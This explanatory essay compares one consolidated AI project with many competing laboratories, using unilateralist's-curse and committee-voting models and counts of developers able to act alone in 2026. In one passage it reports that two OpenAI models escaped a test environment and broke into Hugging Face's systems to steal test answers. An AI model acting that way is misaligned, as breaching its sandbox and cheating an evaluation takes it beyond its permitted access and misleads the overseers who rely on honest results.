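# How Many People Can Act Alone in One AI Project Compared with Many Laboratories

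## The question and the two arrangements compared

Several companies, mostly American or Chinese, compete to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Writers on AI policy have asked whether a single project, run by one country or a group of countries, should take over that work. A merger could leave fewer people able to take a dangerous or irreversible step on their own, because one project would have one set of managers and could require several of them to approve anything risky. But the people who could still act alone would hold more power than the head of any one company does now. Comparing the two arrangements means working out who could carry out a given act without anyone else's consent.

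Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is one such act. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. For example, a company might have a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and block such requests with filters on its own servers. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the filters, or retrain it until it stopped refusing.

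If five independent companies each had a model like this, the chief executive of any one of them could order its publication, even if the other four objected. In a single project whose rules required a director, a safety board and a government representative all to agree, none of the three could order publication alone. In either arrangement, an engineer with access to the model's files might copy them and post them online.

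### Release points and veto points

A unilateral decision point is a person or body that can bring about a given act without anyone else's consent. It is called a release point when the act is to go ahead with something, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights. A veto point is a person or body that can stop an act by refusing consent. Each of the five chief executives is therefore a release point for their own company's model, while the director, the board and the government representative are only veto points. The engineer is an insider, someone inside an organisation whose access lets them act without official approval, and so is also a release point, though not an official one.

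A person's veto usually applies only within their own organisation. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If those gaps are right, when one company refuses to build or publish something dangerous, a rival will face the same choice some months later.

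Publishing a model's weights differs from other ways of putting it to use because a developer that keeps the weights to itself can still withdraw the model. Internal deployment, in which a company runs a model only for its own staff and research, can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. A company can also withdraw models that it offers to customers from its own servers. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

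Nobody can do this with published weights, because copies on other people's machines go on working after the publisher deletes the file from its own website. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) are already pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. A company therefore cannot undo the mistake of publishing a dangerous model, whereas if it wrongly holds back a harmless one this month, it can publish it next month, and the mistake has only delayed the release.

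### What counts as one project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, discusses whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Hadshar and Davidson count development as centralised when only one project does pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Following that definition, a consolidated project is an arrangement in which only one organisation trains the most capable models in its jurisdiction or coalition. In multipolar development, several independent organisations train models at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable models that exist. The present arrangement is multipolar. Amodei (2026), in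 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

The definition is relative to a jurisdiction because a merger of every American laboratory would not affect the Chinese laboratories. Even if all Western laboratories merged, the world would still have more than one frontier developer.

Several laboratories remain separate projects even under strict regulation. Hadshar and Davidson explicitly say that rules enforcing good safety practice, or requiring permission for new training runs, do not create a consolidated project. They treat such rules as a better version of having several projects. One example they give is a central body that would have to approve any company's plan to train a significantly more capable model. They make this distinction because their main worry about centralisation is that one project would have sole control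 of an extremely powerful technology, which a regulator does not create.

A second reason to distinguish a licensing body from a consolidated project is that they differ in their effect on who holds model weights. A licensing body could veto new training, but it would not by itself affect existing models, whose weights would remain with several separate organisations. The law could also forbid publishing weights, and most companies would presumably obey, but an insider or an executive willing to break the law could still publish them. A consolidated project would reduce the number of organisations that hold weights.

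### The unilateralist's curse

Having many release points is a worry even if nobody at any of them is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of a sports team planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. One player thinks the coach would have more fun knowing in advance and lets the plan slip, though all the others think the surprise is worth keeping. That player wanted a good party as much as the others did, but one person's view still decided the outcome for the whole team.

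Bostrom and colleagues call the general pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, it happens too often, because the most optimistic one decides. Even if nobody is biased, each person's estimate of a bad idea will be off by some random amount, so adding people makes it more likely that at least one will mistake it for a good idea. Averaging the estimates would cancel much of the error, but a person who can act alone can rely on their own estimate.

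The curse is worse when the step is irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues describe Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin expected little harm and some good hunting, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Published weights are more like the rabbits than the party, because they can spread and nobody can recall them.

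Veto points produce the opposite error. When any member of a group can block a step, the most pessimistic member decides, and good steps are taken too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, though they acknowledge that national interest explains some of those vetoes. A project that needs three signatures before it publishes anything will publish fewer dangerous models, but it will also hold back some that would have done more good than harm.

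The curse describes AI laboratories only if their leaders really disagree about the merits of a release, and at least in public they do. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting that position. Amodei responded three days later by calling for mandatory safety testing, but not a blanket ban. Financial interests make this an imperfect example, since Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips, and Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps. Still, it shows that leaders of large AI companies can reach quite different views of what is safe to publish when they look at the same technology.

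### The claim and what it takes to test it

The claim to test is that consolidation reduces the number of people who can act alone but raises the stakes of what each of them does. The first half seems to follow almost from counting, since one organisation has fewer chief executives than five. Hadshar and Davidson give reasons for the second half. A single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. If its one model leaked, there might also be no similarly capable model in friendly hands to defend against it.

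The comparison between the two arrangements depends on four factors. Two of them are the number of people or bodies able to take part in the decision and the approval rule, which sets whether the act needs the consent of one person, a majority or everyone. Five people who can each publish alone are a much greater danger than five who must all agree.

The correlation of judgments is the degree to which deciders err in the same direction on the same question, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Five chief executives who rely on the same safety tests may all be wrong together, which makes them closer to one decider than to five. Correlation therefore makes many release points less dangerous than their number suggests. It also makes many veto points less safe, because if three signatories inside a single project all trust one briefing, the second and third signatures add little protection.

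Stakes per actor, the last of the four, means the harm that would follow from a wrongful act at one decision point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger cut the chance of a wrongful release to a fifth but made such a release ten times as harmful. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the damage, would double. Having fewer release points therefore does not guarantee a safer arrangement.

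The number of organisations is a poor guide to the number of people who can act alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn profiles, that puts the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 26,259 in July 2026. Presumably far fewer of them could copy a frontier model's weights unaided, and knowing the number of companies barely helps to estimate how many.

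A merger would not necessarily bring that number down, either. Hadshar and Davidson observe that some weak points in protecting weights from theft increase with the number of projects, and others with total size. Five companies have five security systems that might fail, while a single project has one. But a single project that grew larger than the five companies combined could have more people and buildings, and so more ways in. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that a well-designed single project might let many private companies fine-tune its models (adjust them by further training) and sell the results. If the fine-tuning took place on the project's own servers, the project would keep the weights to itself. If it gave the companies the weights, each company would become a new release point for the same model, and there would be about as many release points as before the merger.

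### The debate in late 2026

In late 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies are debating how many organisations should work at the frontier and under what common limits. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 on 2 August. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but wrote that competitive pressure discourages each company and each country from slowing alone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*,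 summarises them in Chinese: an international body to enforce safety standards, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman favoured; a merger of the main laboratories, or of their output, modelled on the physics centre CERN; and a single company that deprives all the others of computing power, which Altman called obviously bad. Outside the companies, the philosopher William MacAskill has set out what a single international project might look like, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause and then a negotiated international slowdown, for which *AI 2040: Plan A* offers one model. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want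 the laboratories to agree on those limits among themselves. They still want companies to compete, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

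## How the approval rule turns individual errors into collective ones

Suppose that five people each have about a one in six chance of mistaking a particular bad proposal for a good one. If any of them can carry it out alone, it goes ahead more often than not. If all five have to agree, it goes ahead about one time in ten thousand. The people are equally fallible in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the approval rule.

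These figures and the arithmetic below assume that people make mistakes independently. If their judgments were correlated, the two rules would give more similar results.

### When any one actor is enough

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple probability model of the unilateralist's curse. An initiative has a true value V, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse. Each of N actors wants to go ahead only if V is positive, but has only an estimate of V, equal to V plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative.

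Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. If V is negative, an actor wrongly favours the initiative whenever the error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means bigger than −V. The chance of that is

p = 1 − F(−V).

All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that V is measured in units of the typical error. For an initiative with V = −1, each actor has a 15.9% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that someone goes ahead is 29.2% with two actors, 57.8% with five, 82.2% with ten and 96.8% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four actors, but the figure is 49.9%.

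The result depends heavily on how bad the initiative is compared with the typical error. With five actors, an initiative at V = −0.5 goes ahead 84.2% of the time, and one at V = −2 only 10.9% of the time. Obviously terrible initiatives are therefore fairly unlikely to go ahead. But even a potential disaster can be only mildly bad by this measure if people's estimates of its value are off by a similarly large amount. This may well be true of a new AI model whose dangers are hard to measure before release.

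N includes everyone who could take the step, even people nobody has thought of. One of the paper's examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism themselves and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

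Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If many bidders independently estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it, and so pays too much. Adding bidders makes this worse. A large group can still decide well by majority vote, which follows the middle estimate rather than the highest. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

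### When several people must agree

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging a pair of fallible managers who screen proposals. In a polyarchy, either manager can accept a proposal, and each reviews what the other rejects. In a hierarchy, both must approve. If each manager would accept a given proposal with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p), and the hierarchy with probability p². For the bad initiative above, the probability of acceptance is 29.2% in the polyarchy and 2.5% in the hierarchy.

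The same reasoning extends to larger groups. If k people must all approve, the chance of acceptance is p^k. If approval from any k members of a committee of n is enough, the chance is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) over every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. If a proposal can go ahead by any of m separate routes, each needing k approvals, the chance is 1 − (1 − p^k)^m.

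The table applies these formulas to two initiatives, a bad one with V = −1 and a good one with V = +1. Each person misjudges each one 15.9% of the time.

| Approval rule | Bad initiative goes ahead | Good initiative is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one of five | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| All of three | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| All of five | 0.01% | 57.8% |
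| Two of three | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Any of five groups, each needing all three members | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Requiring three independent approvals almost eliminates the bad initiative but also blocks the good one 40% of the time. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) compares unanimity with polyarchy and points out that adding vetoes raises the standard an initiative must meet. In the present example, an initiative has an even chance of going ahead at a value of −1.13 when any one of five can act, and at +1.13 when all five must agree.

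Bostrom and colleagues treat this excess of caution as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Security Council's vetoes and with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. An international treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it has the same weakness, as does a pause in AI development that works only if every leading laboratory joins. When there are many independent laboratories, any one of them may therefore be able to prevent a useful pause as well as make a dangerous release.

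Whether to require one approval or several depends on how much harm the errors do. In Sah and Stiglitz's analysis of two managers, the structure matters only when the managers disagree, because a polyarchy then accepts the proposal and a hierarchy rejects it. The hierarchy is therefore better if the proposals that divide its managers would, on average, do more harm than good.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. They summarise the stakes as the ratio of the expected loss from bad proposals to the expected gain from good ones, if every proposal went ahead. When this ratio is 1 and people are equally prone to both kinds of error, a simple majority is the best rule. As the ratio rises, the committee should require more approvals.

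With the 15.9% error rate used here, their formula implies that a committee of three should require unanimity once the ratio exceeds about 5.3. Above that same ratio, a committee of five should require four approvals, and it should require all five only once the ratio exceeds about 149. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is irreversible, so the ratio could easily be that high. The same committee could reasonably use a looser rule for decisions it can reverse, such as offering a model to customers from its own servers.

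The last row of the table matters most for comparing laboratories. Five laboratories that each require three approvals let the bad initiative through 2.0% of the time, five times as often as a single project with three approvals. They block the good one only 1.1% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the single project. Sah and Stiglitz call this structure a polyarchy of hierarchies and liken it, loosely, to a market economy. They show that, with suitable numbers of routes and approvals, it can make fewer errors of both kinds than a single decider. They also show that enough layers of such structures would screen proposals perfectly, and that only the cost of so many reviews prevents this.

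The table makes it easy to overlook how many independent judges are needed, which is fifteen for five laboratories with three approvals each and three for the single project. Later research found that intermediate structures also need more people to screen better, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). These structures achieve combinations of errors that pure hierarchies and polyarchies cannot. Making the judges independent is harder than finding enough of them. Correlated errors change which voting rule is best, and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines this problem for groups of AI systems.

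### A test on mutual funds

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large empirical test of Sah and Stiglitz's predictions. It studied American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks. Because funds have to disclose what they own, a researcher can see the good investments a fund passed up as well as the bad ones it made. Most organisations keep no record of what they turned down.

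Csaszar studied 609 funds and their 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. He used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to determine how each fund made decisions. Of the funds, 324 had a single manager each. In another 233, several managers decided together, and Csaszar treated these as requiring unanimity. In the remaining 52, several managers each invested part of the money independently.

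A fund made an error of commission when it bought a stock that later earned less than the average of the stocks it could have bought, and an error of omission when it failed to buy one that earned more. Because funds had different stocks to choose from, Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same stocks and measured how many standard deviations its errors, weighted by size, were from theirs.

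The differences were in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Funds with independent managers bought 26.1 stocks a quarter on average, against 15.9 for funds that decided unanimously. The funds with independent managers also made fewer errors of omission (−0.28, against −0.12) and more errors of commission (+0.28, against +0.10). Funds with a single manager fell in between on both measures, but their differences from the unanimous funds were not statistically significant. The gaps between independent and unanimous funds remained after Csaszar controlled for the fund's size, its parent company's size, its riskiness and the type of stock it bought.

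The effects were small. All the variables together explained only about 2% of the variation in errors of omission and 1% in errors of commission. Because stock prices are so hard to predict, Csaszar regards this as a severe test and expects larger effects elsewhere. But he could not observe funds changing from one structure to another, so some unmeasured difference between the funds could explain the effects. He also assumed unanimity whenever Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, so some funds in the unanimous group may have used looser rules.

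For a fund, missing a dollar of gains costs as much as losing a dollar. Total error was about the same under all three structures, so changing the approval rule only replaced one kind of mistake with another. This is good evidence that approval rules affect real decisions in roughly the way the formulas predict. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in an AI laboratory, where one wrong release could do far more harm than many missed opportunities.

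### Many judges of one act, or many separate gambles

The curse concerns many actors who judge the same act. More laboratories could also mean more danger because each builds a separate system. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made this point after Forethought released its note on a single Western project in December 2024, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. Every laboratory that builds its own system draws again, and one bad draw could be catastrophic.

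If each of m systems independently has a chance d of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − d)^m. With a 5% risk per system, the chance for five systems is 22.6%. The formula has the same form as the one for the unilateralist's curse, but the remedies differ. When five laboratories are deciding whether to publish one dangerous model, pooling their evidence can correct the most optimistic among them. Pooling does much less to reduce the combined risk from five separate systems, because all five laboratories could correctly estimate the risk at 5% per system, decide that it was worth taking and each run their own.

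Each draw from the urn represents one system, so a single project that trained five new systems would also draw five times. The commenter argued that a single project could draw more slowly. It could inspect each system carefully, use any aligned ones to improve alignment research, and draw again only once the odds were better. Separate laboratories under competitive pressure would find it harder to wait, and racing might lead them to neglect safety, which would put more bad balls in the urn.

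Hadshar agreed that the argument was important, but replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She was not sure that going from one project to two or three would be harmful overall. She also worried more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about misaligned systems that existed alongside powerful aligned ones. Davidson went further and argued that one responsible laboratory could greatly improve everyone's prospects, for example by finding and sharing a scalable way to align AI. It could also produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking AI, which would push every other developer to take more care.

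Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two in five chance of solving it. If five projects each independently had that chance, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. Adding projects makes both outcomes more likely, so the disagreement is about whether one project's success can make up for another's failure.

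The commenter doubted that it could, because destroying is easier than protecting. The commenter also argued that an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would not help much, and that companies would be reluctant to give competitors a valuable discovery. Davidson thought that the benefits of one good laboratory would outweigh the harm from a bad one at the capabilities of the time and for a few more years. He accepted that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that threaten the whole world. On that view, the case for fewer projects grows stronger as the systems become more dangerous. But that case depends on reducing the number of draws, so a merger helps only if the merged project draws less often than the separate projects would have.

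### Whether careful actors escape the curse

The curse assumes that people act as soon as an initiative looks good to them, but sensible people might be more careful. Experienced bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than they think the item is worth, and Bostrom and colleagues describe an equivalent for actors who can each take a step alone. An actor's decision makes a difference only if everyone else holds back. Each actor should therefore ask how good the initiative is likely to be if all the others have looked at it and decided against it. Because those decisions are evidence against the initiative, the actor should go ahead only if their own initial estimate is well above zero.

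How far above depends on the number of actors. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, define the best threshold T as the one that maximises the integral, over all values of V, of

V × P(V) × [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N].

Here P(V) describes how common initiatives of each value are, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one actor's estimate exceeds the threshold T. If the values of initiatives are also normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

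If four actors all raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one of them carries out the bad initiative (V = −1) falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. All four then pass up the equally good initiative (V = 1) 6.3% of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of 0. But if only three raise their threshold and the fourth still acts on any estimate above zero, the chance that someone carries out the bad initiative is 21.5%.

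Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in practice. It requires them to know roughly how many others could act, how common bad initiatives are and how large everyone's errors tend to be. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are willing to be cautious, but even those who are might not know how cautious to be.

Competition can also push the threshold in the other direction. The actors in the model care only about the common good and not about who takes the step, but AI developers may care a great deal about who takes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing towards AGI and finds that a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's becomes more willing to go first as its fear of a catastrophe grows. Since each developer can believe that it is the careful one, sincere worry about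 safety can lead both to race harder.

Actors who cannot correct their own judgment might still agree on a rule for deciding. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. In their simulations with five actors, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value. In a real case they cite, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

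Existing laws can also counter the unilateralist's curse, but only within their jurisdiction. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if every laboratory defers to its own government, the most optimistic government decides, and the curse reappears between countries.

Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but thinks society usually copes with the problem. A single city is unlikely to try to cool the planet over the world's objections, even if it could afford to, because countries have long experience negotiating over such things. Not every individual needs to be cautious, either. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on for further development, since many later tests exist to catch the danger.

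That reassurance depends on the later tests. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has further chances to catch a mistake, as the drug developer does, but one that publishes the weights does not. Armstrong makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. He excludes the AI of 2016, but the systems laboratories are building now are much closer to the future AI he had in mind.

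### The record of useful defiance

A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, cites examples including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved Americans to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a small part of that problem.

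One of the essay's examples supports vetoes. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He acted as a veto point, because passing on the warning might have led to a catastrophic act. Semmelweis is a better case for acting alone, but if he had been wrong about washing hands, his colleagues could have stopped doing it. Several readers similarly argued in reply to the essay that new technology increasingly lets individuals do things that nobody can undo.

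In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues call it embarrassing that their principle seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. The curse may also have helped in the past by offsetting an even stronger habit of deferring to authority, in which case removing it makes sense only where that habit has weakened. Or humanity may have been lucky. If centuries of successful defiance all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well, they are closer to one large bet that paid off than to overwhelming evidence against the principle.

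That last point limits what we can learn about AI from history. The outcome of publishing a dangerous model's weights depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have the same model, and a long run of good results from open science does not show that they can.

Daniel Ellsberg's case is harder to answer. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a fair vote might have to include outsiders, such as the American public, many of whom would have wanted to know. The 2013 version adds that better coordination is not always desirable. If each boss in a criminal cartel can break it up by leaving, society is better off when the bosses find it hard to act together.

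In a single AI project, a rule that stops any one employee from publishing model weights protects the public from the employee who is most optimistic about releasing them. If the rule covered all information, it would also stop an employee from revealing that the project's leaders were abusing their power. A project could require several approvals before anyone released weights and still let any employee report misconduct to a court or legislature without permission.

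## Which AI developers can act alone

The formulas for the unilateralist's curse use N, the number of actors who could take a step alone. For AI developers, this number depends on the step. In late 2026, about three companies could train a model more capable than any that exists, while far more organisations could use a somewhat weaker model to speed up their own AI research.

### How to count

Counting the developers that can act alone starts with an exact description of the act. "Releasing a model" might mean selling access to it or publishing its weights, and these need separate counts. The next step is to specify what the act requires, such as a model of a given capability or enough chips to train one. The count also needs a time period, because a developer that lacks the capability today may have it by next summer. It includes every developer that will have the capability within that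 period, except those that would need outside permission. Each developer counted is a unilateral decision point for that act, whatever approvals it requires internally.

A regulator or supplier prevents a developer from acting alone only if it would learn about the act in time, has the power to refuse and could enforce the refusal. A company that has promised to consult an auditor but may ignore the advice can still act alone. An authority that can intervene only after the act can have a model withdrawn from its developer's servers, but it cannot undo the publication of weights.

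### Four acts and four counts

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It also lists eight other developers of frontier models: Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (which owns xAI), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The list omits Alibaba and several other Chinese companies, but it is long enough to show how the number of developers that can act alone changes from act to act.

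Only the three leaders are likely to train a model beyond the current frontier in the next six months. No American law requires them to get permission first, so all three can act alone.

The same three could then offer such a model to the public without permission. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, so probably none of the three could keep a model on sale against the government's wishes.

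More developers can act alone in using a model internally for AI research. Only the leaders can do this with the most capable models, but all eleven developers can do it with slightly weaker ones. So can any university, company or government agency with enough chips to run a downloaded open-weight model.

The number of developers that could act alone by publishing weights depends on how capable the model is. Chinese developers have already published models only months behind the frontier, so at that level one more developer's restraint makes little difference. Only the three leaders could now publish weights as capable as today's best model, but all eleven might be able to within a year.

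| Act | Developers able to do it without outside permission |
|---|---|
| Train a model beyond the present frontier within six months | 3 |
| Keep such a model on sale in the US against the government's wishes | Probably 0 |
| Use a model as capable as the best open-weight ones for AI research | More than 11 |
| Publish weights as capable as today's best model | 3 now, perhaps 11 within a year |

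### Why a fixed capability spreads

The last row grows because other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models from all countries lagged by about three months on average. Both estimates predate the current models, but the first is consistent with the six to twelve months that Amodei gave in November 2026.

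Bergal, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, wrote that large organisations make most of the progress, but smaller teams are close behind and can reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Chips also get cheaper, and secret methods leak or other people discover them independently. Some developers catch up through distillation, which means training their own model on a better model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has frequently warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distil its models.

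If each developer trails the frontier by a fixed number of months, it gains each new capability that many months after the capability first appears. The number of developers with a given capability can therefore rise over time, and it falls only if developers close down. As an illustration, if the three leaders have no lag, the two Chinese companies on the list lag by seven months and the other six lag by a year, then three developers have today's best capability now, five will have it after seven months and eleven after twelve. The number at the frontier stays at three, because the leaders keep moving ahead while the others reach today's level.

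The curse is much worse with more developers. If developers err independently, at the same 15.9% rate as before, the chance that at least one goes ahead with a bad release is 40.4% with three developers and 85.0% with eleven. In practice, the later developers would have had a year to see what the leaders' models could do, which should improve their judgment.

Forecasts of computing power show the same contrast. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated how many models would exceed certain numbers of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of training. By the end of 2028 they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also forecast how many models would use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest training run to date, a threshold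 that rises as training runs grow. Their median forecast was nearly flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. One developer can train several models, so the number of developers will be smaller.

The number of developers at the frontier could fall. If each generation of models needs a much larger data centre than the last, some of today's leaders may be unable to afford one.

### Who can stop an American developer

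On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He then lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to conditions. DW reports that these included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

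OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, without waiting for a letter of its own, and the administration cleared a general launch in July. The Center for American Progress calls this licensing in all but name, even though the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary scheme and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

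The Commerce Department can use this veto without consulting anyone. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could block one company's model and approve one from a competitor his family had invested in.

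A court might also take the power away. The department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had consistently held that remote use of software is not one, as Mayer Brown points out. One of Anthropic's customers has sued. The government would have a stronger case against publishing weights, since access to weights is probably a release of technology in the legal sense, according to Harvard Law Review. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government would have to issue an order before the weights were public. An export order also does not stop American staff from training a model or using it internally.

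The newest American arrangement gives no one new power to block anything. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is about AI in general, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to put the accord into practice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

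None of this takes a company off the list of developers that can act alone. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes the option of letting the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. If Clayton allows this and members have to obey the organisation, the list could change.

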